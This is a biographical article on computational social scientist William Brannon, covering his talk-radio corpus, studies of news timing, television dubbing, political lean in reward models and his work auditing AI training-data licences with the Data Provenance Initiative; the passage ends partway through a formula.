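# William Brannon: career, research and work on AI training data

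## Brannon's training, his years at MIT and his first published corpus

William Brannon is a computational social scientist who uses statistical models and very large bodies of text to study how people talk about news and politics. He did his graduate work in Deb Roy's research group at the Media Lab of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where his early subject was American talk radio. His name comes up in debates about artificial intelligence because he is a member of the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers who audit the data used to train AI models. He co-wrote the group's 2024 study *Consent in Crisis*, on how websites restrict the use of their pages for AI.

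Training data is the text, audio, images or video from which an AI model learns. Developers count text training data in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Data provenance is the record of a dataset's sources, makers, licences and later repackaging. A dataset licence sets the conditions on which the makers let other people use it. Terms of service are the contract between a website or an AI service and its users, and they may forbid copying or AI training. A licence and a site's terms can conflict. For example, someone may collect pages from a site whose terms forbid copying and publish them under a permissive licence, and the next user may never learn of the prohibition.

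### Two degrees, and gaps on either side

Brannon received a master's degree from MIT's Program in Media Arts and Sciences in September 2020 and completed his doctoral thesis there in May 2025. Roy supervised both his master's and doctoral theses.

Little is on record about Brannon's education or work before MIT. Neither thesis entry in MIT's repository gives an earlier degree or employer, and the Media Lab's staff list doesn't say when he arrived. He was working with Roy by 2019, when the two published a paper together. The Media Lab now lists him as a past member and former graduate student, and gives no later post.

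Between his two degrees, Brannon's research moved from describing a medium to forecasting opinion. *Language Models as Opinion Models* (Brannon, 2025) begins by comparing Twitter and talk radio. It then uses 28 randomized experiments to test whether large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, can predict how a persuasive message will change people's minds. The average treatment effect in such an experiment is the mean change that a message produces across everyone who receives it. Heterogeneous treatment effects are the differences in that change between groups, such as older and younger respondents, and are often what campaigners and social scientists most want to know.

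Without training on the particular experiments, Brannon's methods predicted these differences between people better than a set of strong baselines, and they also predicted the averages well. Fine-tuning the models (training them further) on news coverage from the time of the experiments raised performance to more than three times the baseline. He also devised a training objective that let a model with 400 million parameters (adjustable numbers) nearly match one with 8 billion at predicting the differences, for a fraction of the running cost.

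The fine-tuned models did worse, though, on experiments and demographic groups that Brannon had held out of their training. He took this as support for theories in which persuasion depends heavily on context. It is also a practical problem, because researchers usually want forecasts for new experiments. The untuned methods may be more useful for this, despite their smaller gains.

### Deb Roy's group and Brannon's co-authors

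According to the World Economic Forum's *Deb Roy* profile, Roy studied at the University of Waterloo and earned his doctorate at MIT, then co-founded and led Bluefin Labs, which analysed social media activity around television. Twitter bought the company in 2013, and Roy became its chief media scientist. He held that post while directing the Laboratory for Social Machines, the Media Lab group whose staff list includes Brannon.

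The laboratory's Electome project is a fair example of its interests. In *MIT Sloan MBA Aims To Transform Politics Via Tech*, Baron (2015) described a plan to analyse talk about the 2016 presidential election on Facebook, Twitter and Reddit, along with Google searches, so that journalists, candidates and the public could see which issues concerned people. Twitter and the Knight Foundation, a charity, supplied most of the money. Twitter therefore funded the laboratory, employed its director and was one of the platforms it studied.

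Roy now directs the Center for Constructive Communication (CCC), also at the Media Lab. The two groups appear to be one continuing team under successive names, judging by their people and publications rather than any announcement of a handover. Brandon Roy, the CCC's head of applied research, also appears on the Laboratory for Social Machines' staff list, and the CCC includes Brannon's 2020 master's thesis among its publications.

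The emphasis has changed more than the staff. Electome measured what people were already saying in public, while much of the present work of the MIT Center for Constructive Communication (CCC) involves setting up conversations and building tools to interpret them. The CCC spent two years gathering neighbourhood conversations with hundreds of Boston residents, and in October 2025 it opened a website where anyone can listen to them. Another project, VoiceTrace, applies data provenance to public consultation by letting residents trace what they told a city or school district through to the resulting summary and decision. The centre also studies AI systems directly. In February 2026 it reported that leading models gave less accurate information to users with weaker English or less formal education, and to users from outside the United States. Roy is also the unpaid chief executive of Cortico,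 a nonprofit he co-founded. According to his WBUR Festival biography, Cortico runs a conversation platform in close collaboration with the CCC.

Jad Kabbara, a research scientist at the Media Lab during this period, worked with Brannon on language models and training data. Brannon's author page in the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-technology papers, lists two 2024 papers they wrote with Roy and others. One presents ConGraT, a method for learning jointly from texts and the network that connects their authors. The other concerns truthfulness and political bias in language models.

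Brannon worked on training data with a partly different group of people. Shayne Longpre and Robert Mahari were graduate students at the Media Lab, and Naana Obeng-Marnu was a research assistant. Longpre, who like Brannon belonged to the Laboratory for Social Machines, is the first author of two early papers from this collaboration, and Mahari is the second. Brannon is sixth of nine authors on *The Data Provenance Project*, just ahead of Kabbara, and fourth of seven on *Data Authenticity, Consent, and Provenance for AI Are All Broken*, from March 2024, after Obeng-Marnu. The professor on the second paper is Alex Pentland, not Roy. Pentland is also the only professor on the MIT Media Lab's *Data Provenance for AI* page, which describes a cross-institutional effort with volunteers from inside and outside universities. The project therefore included people from Roy's group but was not solely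 that group's work.

### RadioTalk

Talk radio is hard to study at scale because broadcasts must first be transcribed. For *RadioTalk*, Beeferman, Brannon and Roy (2019) transcribed a sample of American talk radio broadcast between October 2018 and March 2019. Doug Beeferman, the first author, is a research scientist in Roy's group. The paper appeared in September 2019 at Interspeech, the conference of the International Speech Communication Association, in Graz, Austria.

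The corpus holds about 2.8 billion words from 284,000 hours of radio, an average of roughly 164 words a minute. Brannon's later comparison of radio with Twitter used a larger set of broadcasts, totaling 518,000 hours.

No team could type out that much speech, so the authors used automatic speech recognition, software that converts audio to text. They attached several kinds of label to the result:

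- geographical location, which allows comparison between regions;
- the boundaries between speakers' turns, which divide an unbroken stream of words into stretches by one voice, so that a host's monologue looks different from an exchange with a caller;
- the speaker's gender;
- information about the radio programme, without which a national show and a local one on the same station would run together.

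The transcripts contain many mistakes. The authors put the word error rate at 13.1%. To calculate this figure, one compares the software's output with a human transcript of the same audio, adds up the words that the software got wrong, left out or inserted, and divides the total by the number of words in the human version:

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the human transcript

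An error rate of 13.1% means about one error for every seven or eight words spoken. If that rate held across the whole corpus, it would contain about 370 million errors.

How much transcription errors matter depends on the use. A comparison of how much time stations in Ohio and Texas spent on immigration can tolerate many scattered errors, because the correctly transcribed words will still show the topic. Quotations, however, need to be checked against the audio. Systematic errors are worse than scattered ones. If the software cannot recognize a politician's surname, it may miss the name every time, and a count of mentions will then be wrong however many hours of audio it covers.

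Brannon and his co-authors meant the corpus for researchers in language processing, conversational analysis and the social sciences. Their paper gave descriptive statistics on stations, shows and speakers, along with a few high-level analyses. Brannon went much further the next year in his master's thesis, using new datasets of transcribed radio.

### What the transcripts made it possible to ask

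In *Mapping U.S. talk radio*, Brannon (2020) set out to explain why some stations resemble one another. He considered who owns them, where they are, and how they relate to the wider media, for which he used Twitter as a proxy.

He needed a measure of resemblance. For each station he took the share of airtime that went to each show, which gives a long list of numbers, and compared the lists by their cosine similarity. For two lists *a* and *b* this is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors:

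cosine similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The value is 1 when two stations divide their airtime among shows in the same proportions, and 0 when they have no show in common.

Among talk stations, similarity correlated most strongly with ownership, usually by a large publicly traded company. Public radio stations were more alike overall, which Brannon attributed to nationwide syndication networks such as NPR, the public broadcaster, which sell or supply the same programme to many stations. Programmes and political topics varied surprisingly little from one part of the country to another. The correlation with ownership does not show how far owners impose similar schedules and how far they buy stations that already had them.

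Local shows differed more from each other in their mix of topics than syndicated shows did. Brannon also used the transcripts as training data for models that predicted the partisan lean of a show's listeners. These models did better with the text of local shows, which suggests that local hosts are closer to opinion in their area. But syndicated shows filled the large majority of airtime, even though local production survived on big companies' stations.

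For the Twitter comparison, Brannon looked at who followed whom among a set of influential journalists and politicians. He compared this network with one that connects two radio shows if the same station airs both. The two networks had a similar structure, and hosts discussed much the same topics on air as they did on Twitter. Similar structure does not show that one medium drives the other, and Brannon found only limited evidence that Twitter directly influenced radio. The main exception was a case study of President Trump's tweets, which probably changed what radio hosts talked about. He concluded overall that talk radio, despite its local remnants, makes sense only as part of the national media.

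Other researchers have since built radio collections. *WavePulse* (2024) covered 396 radio streams from all 50 states, recorded continuously for 100 days from late June to late September 2024, a period that included two assassination attempts on a presidential candidate and the sitting president's withdrawal from the race. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) names RadioTalk as its closest predecessor and contrasts the two corpora mainly on coverage. RadioTalk sampled talk radio stations in general, while the newer corpus covers only religious programming but includes nearly every such station that can be heard online. It is therefore the better source on religious broadcasting, but it can't replace RadioTalk for research on other kinds of talk radio.

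## Research on news, speech and language models, 2023 to 2024

After his master's thesis, Brannon continued to compare radio with Twitter, but shifted his focus from the topics discussed on each to how long discussion of a topic lasted. He also studied how professionals dub television, and worked with Roy, Kabbara and others on ConGraT and on political bias in language models. He is the first author of three of these four papers and the second of seven authors on the political bias paper.

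### News on Twitter and on the radio

In *The speed of news in Twitter (X) versus radio*, Brannon and Roy (2024) measured how quickly discussion of an event builds up and dies away in each medium. Commentators often complain that social media have sped up the news, but there had been little large-scale evidence comparing a social platform with a broadcast medium. The data cover September and October 2019, March and April 2020, and January and February 2021.

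| Dataset | Source | Size | Events found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | 144 talk and public stations, 810 shows | 89,203 hours | 130 |
| Elite Twitter | 2,834 accounts, mostly journalists and politicians | 2.6 million tweets | 1,064 |
| General Twitter | random sample of all tweets | 24.0 million tweets | 500 |

The radio recordings came to 517,895 hours before filtering. Brannon and Roy dropped audio they could not match to a station's schedule, shows without news (gardening programmes, most sports talk) and badly transcribed broadcasts. They also kept only one airing of each syndicated episode, so that a host carried by dozens of stations would not be counted once for each station.

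To find events, Brannon and Roy turned each tweet and each radio speaker's turn into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared items within about four and a half hours of each other, and linked a pair only if its similarity was at least five standard deviations above the average. They then used an algorithm for finding communities in networks to split the links into clusters, and counted each cluster of ten or more items as an event. For radio and general Twitter, they kept only events that resembled something on elite Twitter. This removed weather reports, advertisements and memes, but also any story that journalists and politicians on Twitter had ignored, so purely local radio news is probably underrepresented among the 1,694 events.

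Brannon and Roy timed each event from its first tweet or speaker turn. The mean time of the tweets or turns measured how soon the bulk of the discussion came, and the standard deviation measured how spread out it was. Both were lower on elite Twitter than on radio. At every 15-minute mark up to 48 hours, elite Twitter had completed a larger share of its discussion than radio had. General Twitter fell in between when they excluded Covid. The pattern held in all three years, among both liberals and conservatives, and for 38 events they could match across the three datasets.

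These measurements can't show which medium reached a story first, because timing starts separately in each one. If radio hosts pick up a story six hours after Twitter users, the radio event still starts at zero. The ten events that Brannon and Roy picked by hand are more useful for this comparison, because timing starts when each event happened. All ten were announcements with a known time and an obvious keyword, such as the firing of John Bolton as US national security adviser, Purdue Pharma's bankruptcy and Bernie Sanders's withdrawal from the 2020 presidential race. Brannon and Roy counted mentions for four days after each.

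Across the ten hand-picked events, the average mention came 65,133 seconds (about 18 hours) after the event on elite Twitter and 100,065 seconds (nearly 28 hours) after it on radio. These averages are late because stray mentions keep arriving for days. Twitter had the earlier average for every event except Purdue. The difference in spread was much smaller, with standard deviations of 83,412 seconds on Twitter and 92,063 on radio. The events are therefore better evidence that discussion comes sooner on Twitter than that it fades faster there.

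Ten announcements are a small sample, and the choice of events can determine the result in this kind of research. *Same Pipeline, Opposite Conclusions* (Bazyari, Liu and Moran, 2026) compared X, as Twitter is now called, with news outlets by running the same procedure on two sets of events. For events listed on Wikipedia's current-events page, news outlets came first in all six cases with usable data, by a median of 21.6 minutes. For sixteen events from a prediction market, most of them sports fixtures, the median gap was about one second. The study did not look at radio, so it doesn't contradict Brannon and Roy's result, but it is a good reason not to conclude from the 2024 finding that Twitter is first with the news in general.

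Covid was the big exception. In March and April 2020, discussion of the pandemic rose faster on general Twitter than on radio but did not fall away in the usual way. Brannon and Roy inspected these tweets and found people talking constantly about their own lives under the virus, with few distinct stories. They left these events out of their main comparisons between general Twitter and radio.

Brannon and Roy also scored every item for outrage. They gave a language model the text and the sentence "This example is outraged", and used the model's estimate of the probability that the sentence followed from the text. They scored negativity and emotionality the same way. General Twitter scored highest on all three measures and radio lowest. Radio's low outrage score is somewhat surprising, given hosts like Rush Limbaugh and earlier research that found more outrage on talk radio than in political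 blogs. But the radio sample includes public stations, which probably lower the average. Brannon and Roy spot-checked the scores by hand, which should catch gross errors but could miss a consistent difference in how the model treats typed text and transcribed speech.

Over the life of an event, average outrage fell on Twitter and rose on radio, mostly because of which events lasted. Stories with more outrage tended to end sooner on Twitter and run longer on radio, although a few very long-lived events had especially high outrage on both. When Brannon and Roy compared items only with others from the same event, neither trend remained significant at their very strict threshold, so the averages don't show that Twitter users calm down or that radio hosts get angrier as a story goes on.

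The study's main limit is that it uses discussion as a proxy for attention. Brannon and Roy had no audience figures for either medium, so their results describe hosts, journalists, politicians and people who post. A listener may still care about a story after the host drops it. MIT Media Lab's *The speed of news in Twitter versus radio*, a short project summary, goes further than the paper and predicts that people who get their news from social media will experience faster shifts of attention. That may well be true, but Brannon and Roy did not measure it.

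### How professionals dub television

Brannon did the research for *Dubbing in Practice* (Brannon, Virkar and Thompson, 2022) during an internship at Amazon, where both of his co-authors worked. The paper, which appeared in a journal in 2023, examines how voice actors and script adaptors replace a show's dialogue with speech in another language. Scholars had described dubbing mostly through theory and close reading, and engineers were building automatic dubbing systems on assumptions they had not checked against many real dubs.

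The corpus holds 319.57 hours of video from 54 Amazon Studios productions. Most of the comparisons use a 35.68-hour subset from 11 shows with an English original and both German and Spanish dubs. This subset yielded 42,850 matched pairs of original and dubbed lines.

A dubbed line should start and stop with the original, especially when the audience can see the speaker's mouth. Brannon and his coauthors measured this overlap by dividing the time when both actors are speaking by the time when at least one is. If the original runs from second 0 to second 4 and the dub from second 1 to second 5, the overlap is 3/5, or 0.6. The average in the dubs they studied was 0.658. It was 0.684 for lines with the mouth in view and 0.662 for lines without, a surprisingly small difference. Professionals try to match the timing but often miss, even when the audience could notice.

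The assumption about length was less accurate. Engineers had trained translation systems to stay within 10% of the original's number of characters, on the theory that lines of similar length take a similar time to speak. About seven in ten human-dubbed lines fell outside that range. The length ratio also correlated only weakly (0.279) with the overlap in timing.

Lip movement also mattered less than the literature suggested. Brannon and his coauthors sorted speech sounds into visemes, groups of sounds that look alike on the lips, and checked how often the original and dubbed voices produced the same one. They matched only about 12.4% of the time when the speaker's mouth was visible. Small errors in aligning the sounds would lower this figure, so the true rate is probably higher, but it would have to be much higher for lip-matching to be a firm rule.

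The dubbers instead protected speaking rate, translation quality and some of the original delivery. Their pace varied less than the original actors' pace, though it should have varied more if they were speeding up and slowing down to fit the picture. The translations were no worse for lines with the mouth in view, although the study used automatic quality scores and not human raters. When an English actor raised the pitch or energy of a word, the dubbing actor tended to do so on the matching word. This effect was weak but consistent in both languages.

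Brannon and his co-authors concluded that engineers should work on timing directly instead of using character counts as a substitute. Their Amazon colleagues soon tried something similar. In *Jointly Optimizing Translations and Speech Timing to Improve Isochrony in Automatic Dubbing*, Chronopoulou, Thompson and colleagues (2023) trained one model to choose the translation and the duration of its speech together. Outsiders can't rerun the 2022 analysis on the same shows because licensing restrictions kept Brannon and his co-authors from releasing the corpus. Copyright also kept Brannon and Roy from publishing their full radio dataset.

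### ConGraT: matching texts to a network

Many collections of text come with a network, such as tweets whose authors follow each other or scientific papers that cite each other. A model trained on only the text or only the network misses the information in the other. In *ConGraT*, Brannon, Kang and colleagues (2023) trained a text model and a network model to produce similar representations of each text and its place in the network. Brannon is the first of seven authors and the corresponding author, and the team presented the paper at a workshop in 2024.

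The method adapts CLIP, an earlier technique for matching pictures to captions. With tweets, it works like this:

1. Take a batch of *N* tweets along with the account that wrote each one.
2. Use a language model, *F_T*, to turn each tweet into a vector of 768 numbers. Use a graph neural network, *F_G*, to turn each account into a vector of the same length, based on the account's profile text and its connections.
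3. Compute the similarity of every tweet *i* to every account *j*, using the cosine similarity that Brannon had used for radio schedules: *C_ij* = e^τ · cos(*F_T*(*t_i*), *F_G*(*v_j*)). The number τ is learned, and controls how sharply the model separates good matches from bad ones.
4. Adjust both models so that each tweet is most similar to its own author and each author to their own tweet, then repeat with a new batch.

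The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

L = (1 / 2*N*) Σ_i [ H(*C_i,:* , *D_T*^(i)) + H(*C_:,i* , *D_G*^(i)) ]

Here H is the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to the right answer. The row *C_i,:* holds tweet *i*'s similarity to every account, so its term measures how well the model predicts who wrote the tweet. The column *C_:,i* holds account *i*'s similarity to every tweet, so its term measures how well the model predicts which tweet the account wrote. *D_T* and *D_G* are the target answers.

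The new ingredient is in the targets, each of which has the form

*D* = (1 − α) × (true match) + α × (similarity in the network)

With α = 0, only the true author counts as right, while with α = 0.1, a tenth of the credit depends on how many neighbours two accounts share. Mistaking a political reporter for a close colleague is then penalised less than mistaking her for a stranger, which makes sense if connected people write alike. The paper acknowledges that the method has little to offer if they don't.

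Brannon and his co-authors tested ConGraT on medical papers, Wikipedia articles and the tweets of 8,721 public figures. They reported most results as AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random true case above a random false one (0.5 is guessing). The largest gains came on Twitter. The best ConGraT model scored 0.806 at predicting which accounts were connected, against 0.723 for the best baseline, which was trained for exactly that task. ConGraT's best score for predicting a politician's party from the network model's vectors was 0.986, against 0.757 for the baseline. The gains in ordinary language modelling were consistent but tiny.

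The results table in the ConGraT paper does not fully support its claim that every ConGraT model beat the baselines at predicting connections. On the Wikipedia network, the versions with α = 0 scored between 0.897 and 0.908, below the baseline's 0.927. Only the versions with α = 0.1 beat it, at 0.951 and 0.957. The network-based targets therefore seem to matter more in some settings than the general claim suggests.

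The test most relevant to Brannon's other interests was finding communities on Twitter. Groupings based on who follows whom had little to do with what members wrote, while the ConGraT groupings could be predicted much better from the text. A researcher could use them to look for people who discuss the same things and are also socially connected.

### Truthfulness and political lean

A reward model is a language model trained to score text. Developers use the scores to train a chatbot toward high-scoring answers, so any slant in the scores may end up in the chatbot. The reward model usually learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Earlier researchers had found that language models tended to shift to the political left after this kind of training. Suyash Fulay, then a doctoral student in Roy's group, told Communications of the ACM that his team wondered whether the human choices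 were responsible.

Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, first tested three public reward models trained on human preferences. To get political statements that differed in little besides their side, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements on matching topics. MIT News' *Study: Some language reward models exhibit political bias* gives the example of a left-leaning statement that paid family leave "should be mandated by law" and a right-leaning one that it "should be voluntary". All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

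The team then replaced opinions with facts. They trained new reward models to score true statements above false ones, using four datasets:

- TruthfulQA, questions that tempt models into false answers;
- FEVER, claims about people, places and things, based on Wikipedia;
- SciQ, science questions;
- about 4,000 simple truths and falsehoods that the team generated with GPT-4 and Gemini.

They started from Pythia, an open model with public training data, in three sizes from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Eleven of the twelve combinations of size and dataset leaned left, and the lean usually grew with model size.

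The team searched the training data for political content that might explain the lean, found it in about 2% of TruthfulQA and under 1% of the other datasets, and removed it before training. They also tested whether style could be the cause. For example, if false statements and right-leaning ones both used "not" more often, a model might learn to score statements containing that word lower. A simple model based only on short runs of words reproduced the lean on the generated facts but not reliably on the other datasets. Style may therefore explain one of the four results, and the team left the cause of the others open.

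The lean also varied by topic. Both kinds of reward model leaned right on taxes, and the fact-trained ones leaned further right on the death penalty. The preference-trained models leaned furthest left on climate change. The fact-trained models' lean was strongest on labour unions and about average on climate.

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, cites the study in arguing that an honest and harmless model has to lean left, partly because honesty means accepting the scientific consensus on matters like climate and public health. That is a reasonable explanation of why a model might disagree with a climate sceptic, but it explains these results poorly, because there is no comparable consensus that unions are good and the team had removed the explicitly political facts. Hagendorff's argument also depends on treating values such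 as loyalty and authority as outside the aims of alignment, which many conservatives would dispute.

There are simpler objections to the 2024 study. A language model wrote the test statements, and may have written the left-leaning ones more fluently or persuasively. "Left" and "right" here mean the American left and right. The three public reward models differed in training as well as size, so they are weak evidence that size affects political lean. The Pythia results are better evidence, and later work on other models is consistent with them. *Large Means Left* (Exler, Schutera and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots' answers with German party positions and found the strongest lean toward left parties in larger models. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a slant, though prompting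 made many models more neutral.

Newer evidence suggests that the cause is what models learn before they are trained to give scores. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that left-leaning documents were between 1.66 and 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones in the training datasets examined. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models from two families, Llama and Gemma, on identical preference data. The Llama versions still gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and friendship. They traced the difference to the original models.

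They did not test left against right, so this does not settle the question, but it does show a gap in the 2024 design. All the fact-trained models in that study started from Pythia, and they could have kept a political lean that Pythia already had. Testing this would require repeating the experiment with several different starting models and measuring the lean before and after training.

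## Audits of dataset licences and sources, 2023 to 2025

Fulay, Brannon and their colleagues could search their reward models' training data for political content because they knew which four datasets they had used. Developers who train on large public collections often know much less about their data, because a collection can hold hundreds of datasets that other people made, copied and relabelled. From 2023, Brannon helped trace such datasets to their makers and sources as a member of the Data Provenance Initiative.

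### How the initiative began

Shayne Longpre leads the initiative and led its first audit with Robert Mahari. In a 2024 Mozilla Foundation interview, *AI Training Can Undermine the Open Web*, Longpre said the group "developed organically" among researchers who wanted to document the sources, licences and creators of popular datasets. They were surprised that nobody had yet compiled this information in a structured way. By the time of the interview, the group had more than 50 volunteers in 15 countries.

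The initiative has had little money for its size. According to MIT Media Lab's *Data Provenance for AI receives 2024 Infrastructure Fund award*, it won a grant from the Mozilla Foundation's Data Futures Lab, which gave each recipient up to $50,000. The grant came after the first audit and amounted to at most about $1,000 per contributor. The Siegel Family Endowment (2024) reports that the Data Futures Lab no longer exists as a separate programme.

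There is no record of how or why Brannon joined, though he had close colleagues in the group. The Media Lab describes the project as joint work by the CCC and Human Dynamics, Alex Pentland's research group. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the paper on the first audit, lists Brannon, Jad Kabbara and Naana Obeng-Marnu under the CCC. Deb Roy's part is unclear. He is listed as an author in the notice that Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) posted on the site of Cohere, an AI company, but not in the paper.

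Brannon is one of the paper's twelve core contributors. According to the contribution statement, he added eight data collections and helped with the writing and data analysis. Longpre led the audit and wrote most of the software, while Mahari led the legal analysis. In January 2024, Brannon presented the results with Longpre and Obeng-Marnu in a Mozilla speaker series.

### The 2023 licence audit

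The team examined 44 collections containing 1,858 datasets for fine-tuning language models to follow instructions or do particular tasks. They chose collections that many developers already used.

SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset from 2016, is typical of what the auditors had to trace. Its makers took excerpts from 539 popular Wikipedia articles and hired crowd workers to write more than 100,000 questions that the excerpts answer. For a passage on precipitation, one worker wrote the question "What causes precipitation to fall?" and gave the answer "Gravity". The makers published the dataset under a Creative Commons share-alike licence, which requires anyone who publishes an adapted version to do so on the same terms. Longpre and others later repackaged SQuAD in the Flan Collection, which holds 450 datasets by the audit's count.

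A developer who downloads Flan therefore gets the work of Wikipedia's editors, SQuAD's crowd workers and Flan's compilers, along with any conditions attached to that work. Those conditions can conflict when, for example, one dataset's share-alike licence permits commercial use and another's forbids it, because no single licence for an adaptation of both datasets can satisfy both. Mahari and colleagues name Flan as a collection with this problem, so Longpre had encountered it in his own work.

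For each dataset, the annotators went through five steps:

1. They gathered every licence reported on the dataset's collection page, in its paper or on three hosting and indexing sites: GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code.
2. They looked for a licence that the makers had given to the data itself. A licence on the accompanying code did not count, and a Hugging Face label counted only if the makers had uploaded it.
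3. They recorded the type of licence: a standard one, a custom one, a form for requesting permission, or "unspecified" if they found none.
4. They noted whether it limited use to non-commercial or academic purposes, whether it required attribution and whether it had a share-alike clause.
5. They added the data's original source, its makers and how widely people used it, because company lawyers may weigh these as well.

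If a dataset had several licences, the audit used the strictest answer to each question in step 4, so the combined result could be stricter than any one licence. For example, if one licence forbade commercial use and another had a share-alike clause, the audit recorded both restrictions. This rule is sensible for a cautious developer, but it overstates the restrictions where the dataset's makers meant to offer a choice of licences.

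The team's categories differed sharply from those on the three sites:

| Permitted use | Audit | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial | 46.1% | 28% | 25% | 19% |
| Unspecified | 30.7% | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Non-commercial | 19.0% | 0% | 5% | 9% |
| Academic only | 4.3% | 0% | 1% | 3% |

Most usefully, the audit reduced the share of datasets with unspecified licences from around 70% to about 30%. Developers who avoid data without a clear licence could then use hundreds more datasets.

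The best-known error figure comes from Mahari and colleagues, who report that 66% of the Hugging Face licences they analysed belonged in a different category, and that the site's label was often too permissive. Their table gives 1,203 mismatches, or about 65%, but in only 134 of these did both Hugging Face and the team have a licence and the categories conflict. In 894, Hugging Face had no licence and the team found one. In the other 175, Hugging Face showed a licence that the team could not confirm. Hugging Face wrongly indicated that commercial use was allowed for 122 datasets, under 7% of those analysed. These errors are the most likely to get a developer into trouble, since a blank label at least gives some warning. The team thought the usual cause was people mistaking a licence for code for a licence for data.

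Even the figure of 122 depends on how the team classified OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers to develop competing models with its models' output. Many makers of fine-tuning data had used that output. For simplicity, the team counted the terms as a non-commercial licence, but they acknowledged that the terms are a contract rather than a licence and may not bind someone who gets the data from a third party. OpenAI's terms were the second most common "licence" in the audit, at 12.3%, so the makers of some of the 122 datasets may have been willing to allow commercial use.

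The same choice affects the audit's other main finding, a growing divide between data companies can use and data they can't. Non-commercial and academic-only datasets covered more tasks on average (3.4 per dataset, against 1.7 for commercial ones) and drew on more sources. They made up 61% of the datasets released in 2023, up from an average of 20% in earlier years. MIT News' *Transparency is often lacking in datasets used to train large language models* suggests that academics may have grown worried about unintended commercial use of their work. Another likely reason for the increase is that 45.5% of the restricted datasets contained text from AI models, compared with 12.8% of the commercial ones. Part of the divide would disappear if courts decided that OpenAI's terms don't apply to third parties.

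### What a licence can enforce

Dataset licences may matter more for fine-tuning data than for ordinary web text. US law allows some unlicensed copying as fair use, depending partly on whether the new use serves the same purpose as the original. People write novels and news articles to be read, so a developer can argue that training a model on them is a different purpose. That argument is weaker for a dataset like SQuAD, because its makers created it to train models. Mahari and colleagues therefore expected fair use to protect developers less often when they use such datasets.

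A licence helps a dataset's makers only if they own rights in the data. SQuAD's makers may own the questions and perhaps the selection of excerpts, but they don't own Wikipedia's text. The law also varies by country, and one project may involve data from several countries. The team recorded what dataset makers reported about their own licences and warned that this was not legal advice.

Their treatment of missing licences is harder to defend. They argued that makers who attach no licence have imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat the data as open to commercial use, depending on where they are and how much risk they accept. But the paper also explains that creators automatically hold copyright and pass rights on through licences. If so, a developer would normally have no permission to use a dataset without a licence. The 570 datasets whose licences remained unspecified are probably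 riskier to use than the paper suggests.

The journal version, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024), appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in August 2024. It reports the same headline figures as the preprint, with more than 70% of licences omitted and error rates above 50%. Its abstract describes the divide more mildly. The preprint described restricted datasets as "monopolizing important categories", while the journal version describes those categories as tending to have restrictive licences.

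Stella Biderman, who runs the AI research group EleutherAI and did not work on the paper, told MIT News that many policy proposals assume people can correctly identify the licences on data, and that the audit proved this assumption wrong. She co-authored the audit team's next dataset audit.

### The Data Provenance Explorer

The team released its records through a website, the Data Provenance Explorer. Developers can filter the datasets by licence, language, task, source or maker and download the ones that fit. Someone building a commercial chatbot could select dialogue datasets that allow commercial use and exclude any that contain OpenAI output. The tool then produces a data provenance card, a kind of bibliography that lists each dataset with its sources and licences.

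The cards help developers provide the attribution that most of the licences require. A developer who trains on several hundred datasets is unlikely to write all the credits by hand. Cards are also easy to combine when someone merges two collections. MIT Sloan's *Bringing transparency to the data used to train artificial intelligence* lists two other groups of intended users: dataset makers who want to see where data came from and give credit for it, and researchers and policymakers who want an overview of the field.

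An automatic card relies on the annotations behind it, so if a dataset's maker misreported a licence, or had no right to grant one, the card will repeat the mistake. The Explorer also covered dataset licences more fully than the terms of the websites the data came from, which the group examined in its second audit.

### Text, speech and video

In December 2024, Longpre, Singh and colleagues extended the work to 3,916 datasets in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video*, which they revised in 2025. The datasets date from 1990 to 2024 and come from 659 organisations in 67 countries. Brannon is sixth of 43 authors. According to the contribution statement, he was a joint lead on data analysis and visualisation, a more senior role than he had in 2023.

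The audit found that since 2019, web crawls, synthetic data (the output of AI models) and social media platforms such as YouTube had overtaken all other sources of material for these datasets. For video, there are few alternatives at that scale. The initiative's members told the Mozilla Foundation that YouTube and Vimeo hold a huge share of the world's public video, whereas text is spread widely across the web.

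This concentration makes a platform's terms important. Someone may upload a cooking video to YouTube under a licence that lets anyone reuse it, but YouTube's terms can still forbid outsiders from collecting it automatically. A permissively licensed dataset can therefore include the video with the creator's consent and still violate YouTube's terms.

Longpre and colleagues compared the licence on each dataset with the terms of its sources. Non-commercial licences covered 21% of the text, measured in tokens, but 99.8% of the text came from sources with some kind of restriction.

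These two percentages are not quite comparable, because "some kind of restriction" is a broader category than a ban on commercial use. The gap is still wide in a closer comparison across text, speech and video, where fewer than 33% of the datasets had restrictive licences but more than 80% of the source content carried non-commercial restrictions. Counting by tokens or hours also lets one very large web crawl outweigh hundreds of small, carefully licensed collections, so the typical dataset may be less restricted than the typical token.

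The audit shows that a dataset's licence is a poor guide to what the original sources allow. The figures don't mean that 99.8% of the text is illegal to use, because a developer who downloads a finished dataset may never have agreed to YouTube's terms. The same uncertainty arose over OpenAI's output in the 2023 audit, but it now applies to nearly all the text.

Both audits also looked at whose languages the data contained. In 2023 the team scored each country *k* by how well the datasets covered the languages its people speak:

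*S_k* = Σ_l ( *p_kl* × number of datasets containing language *l* )

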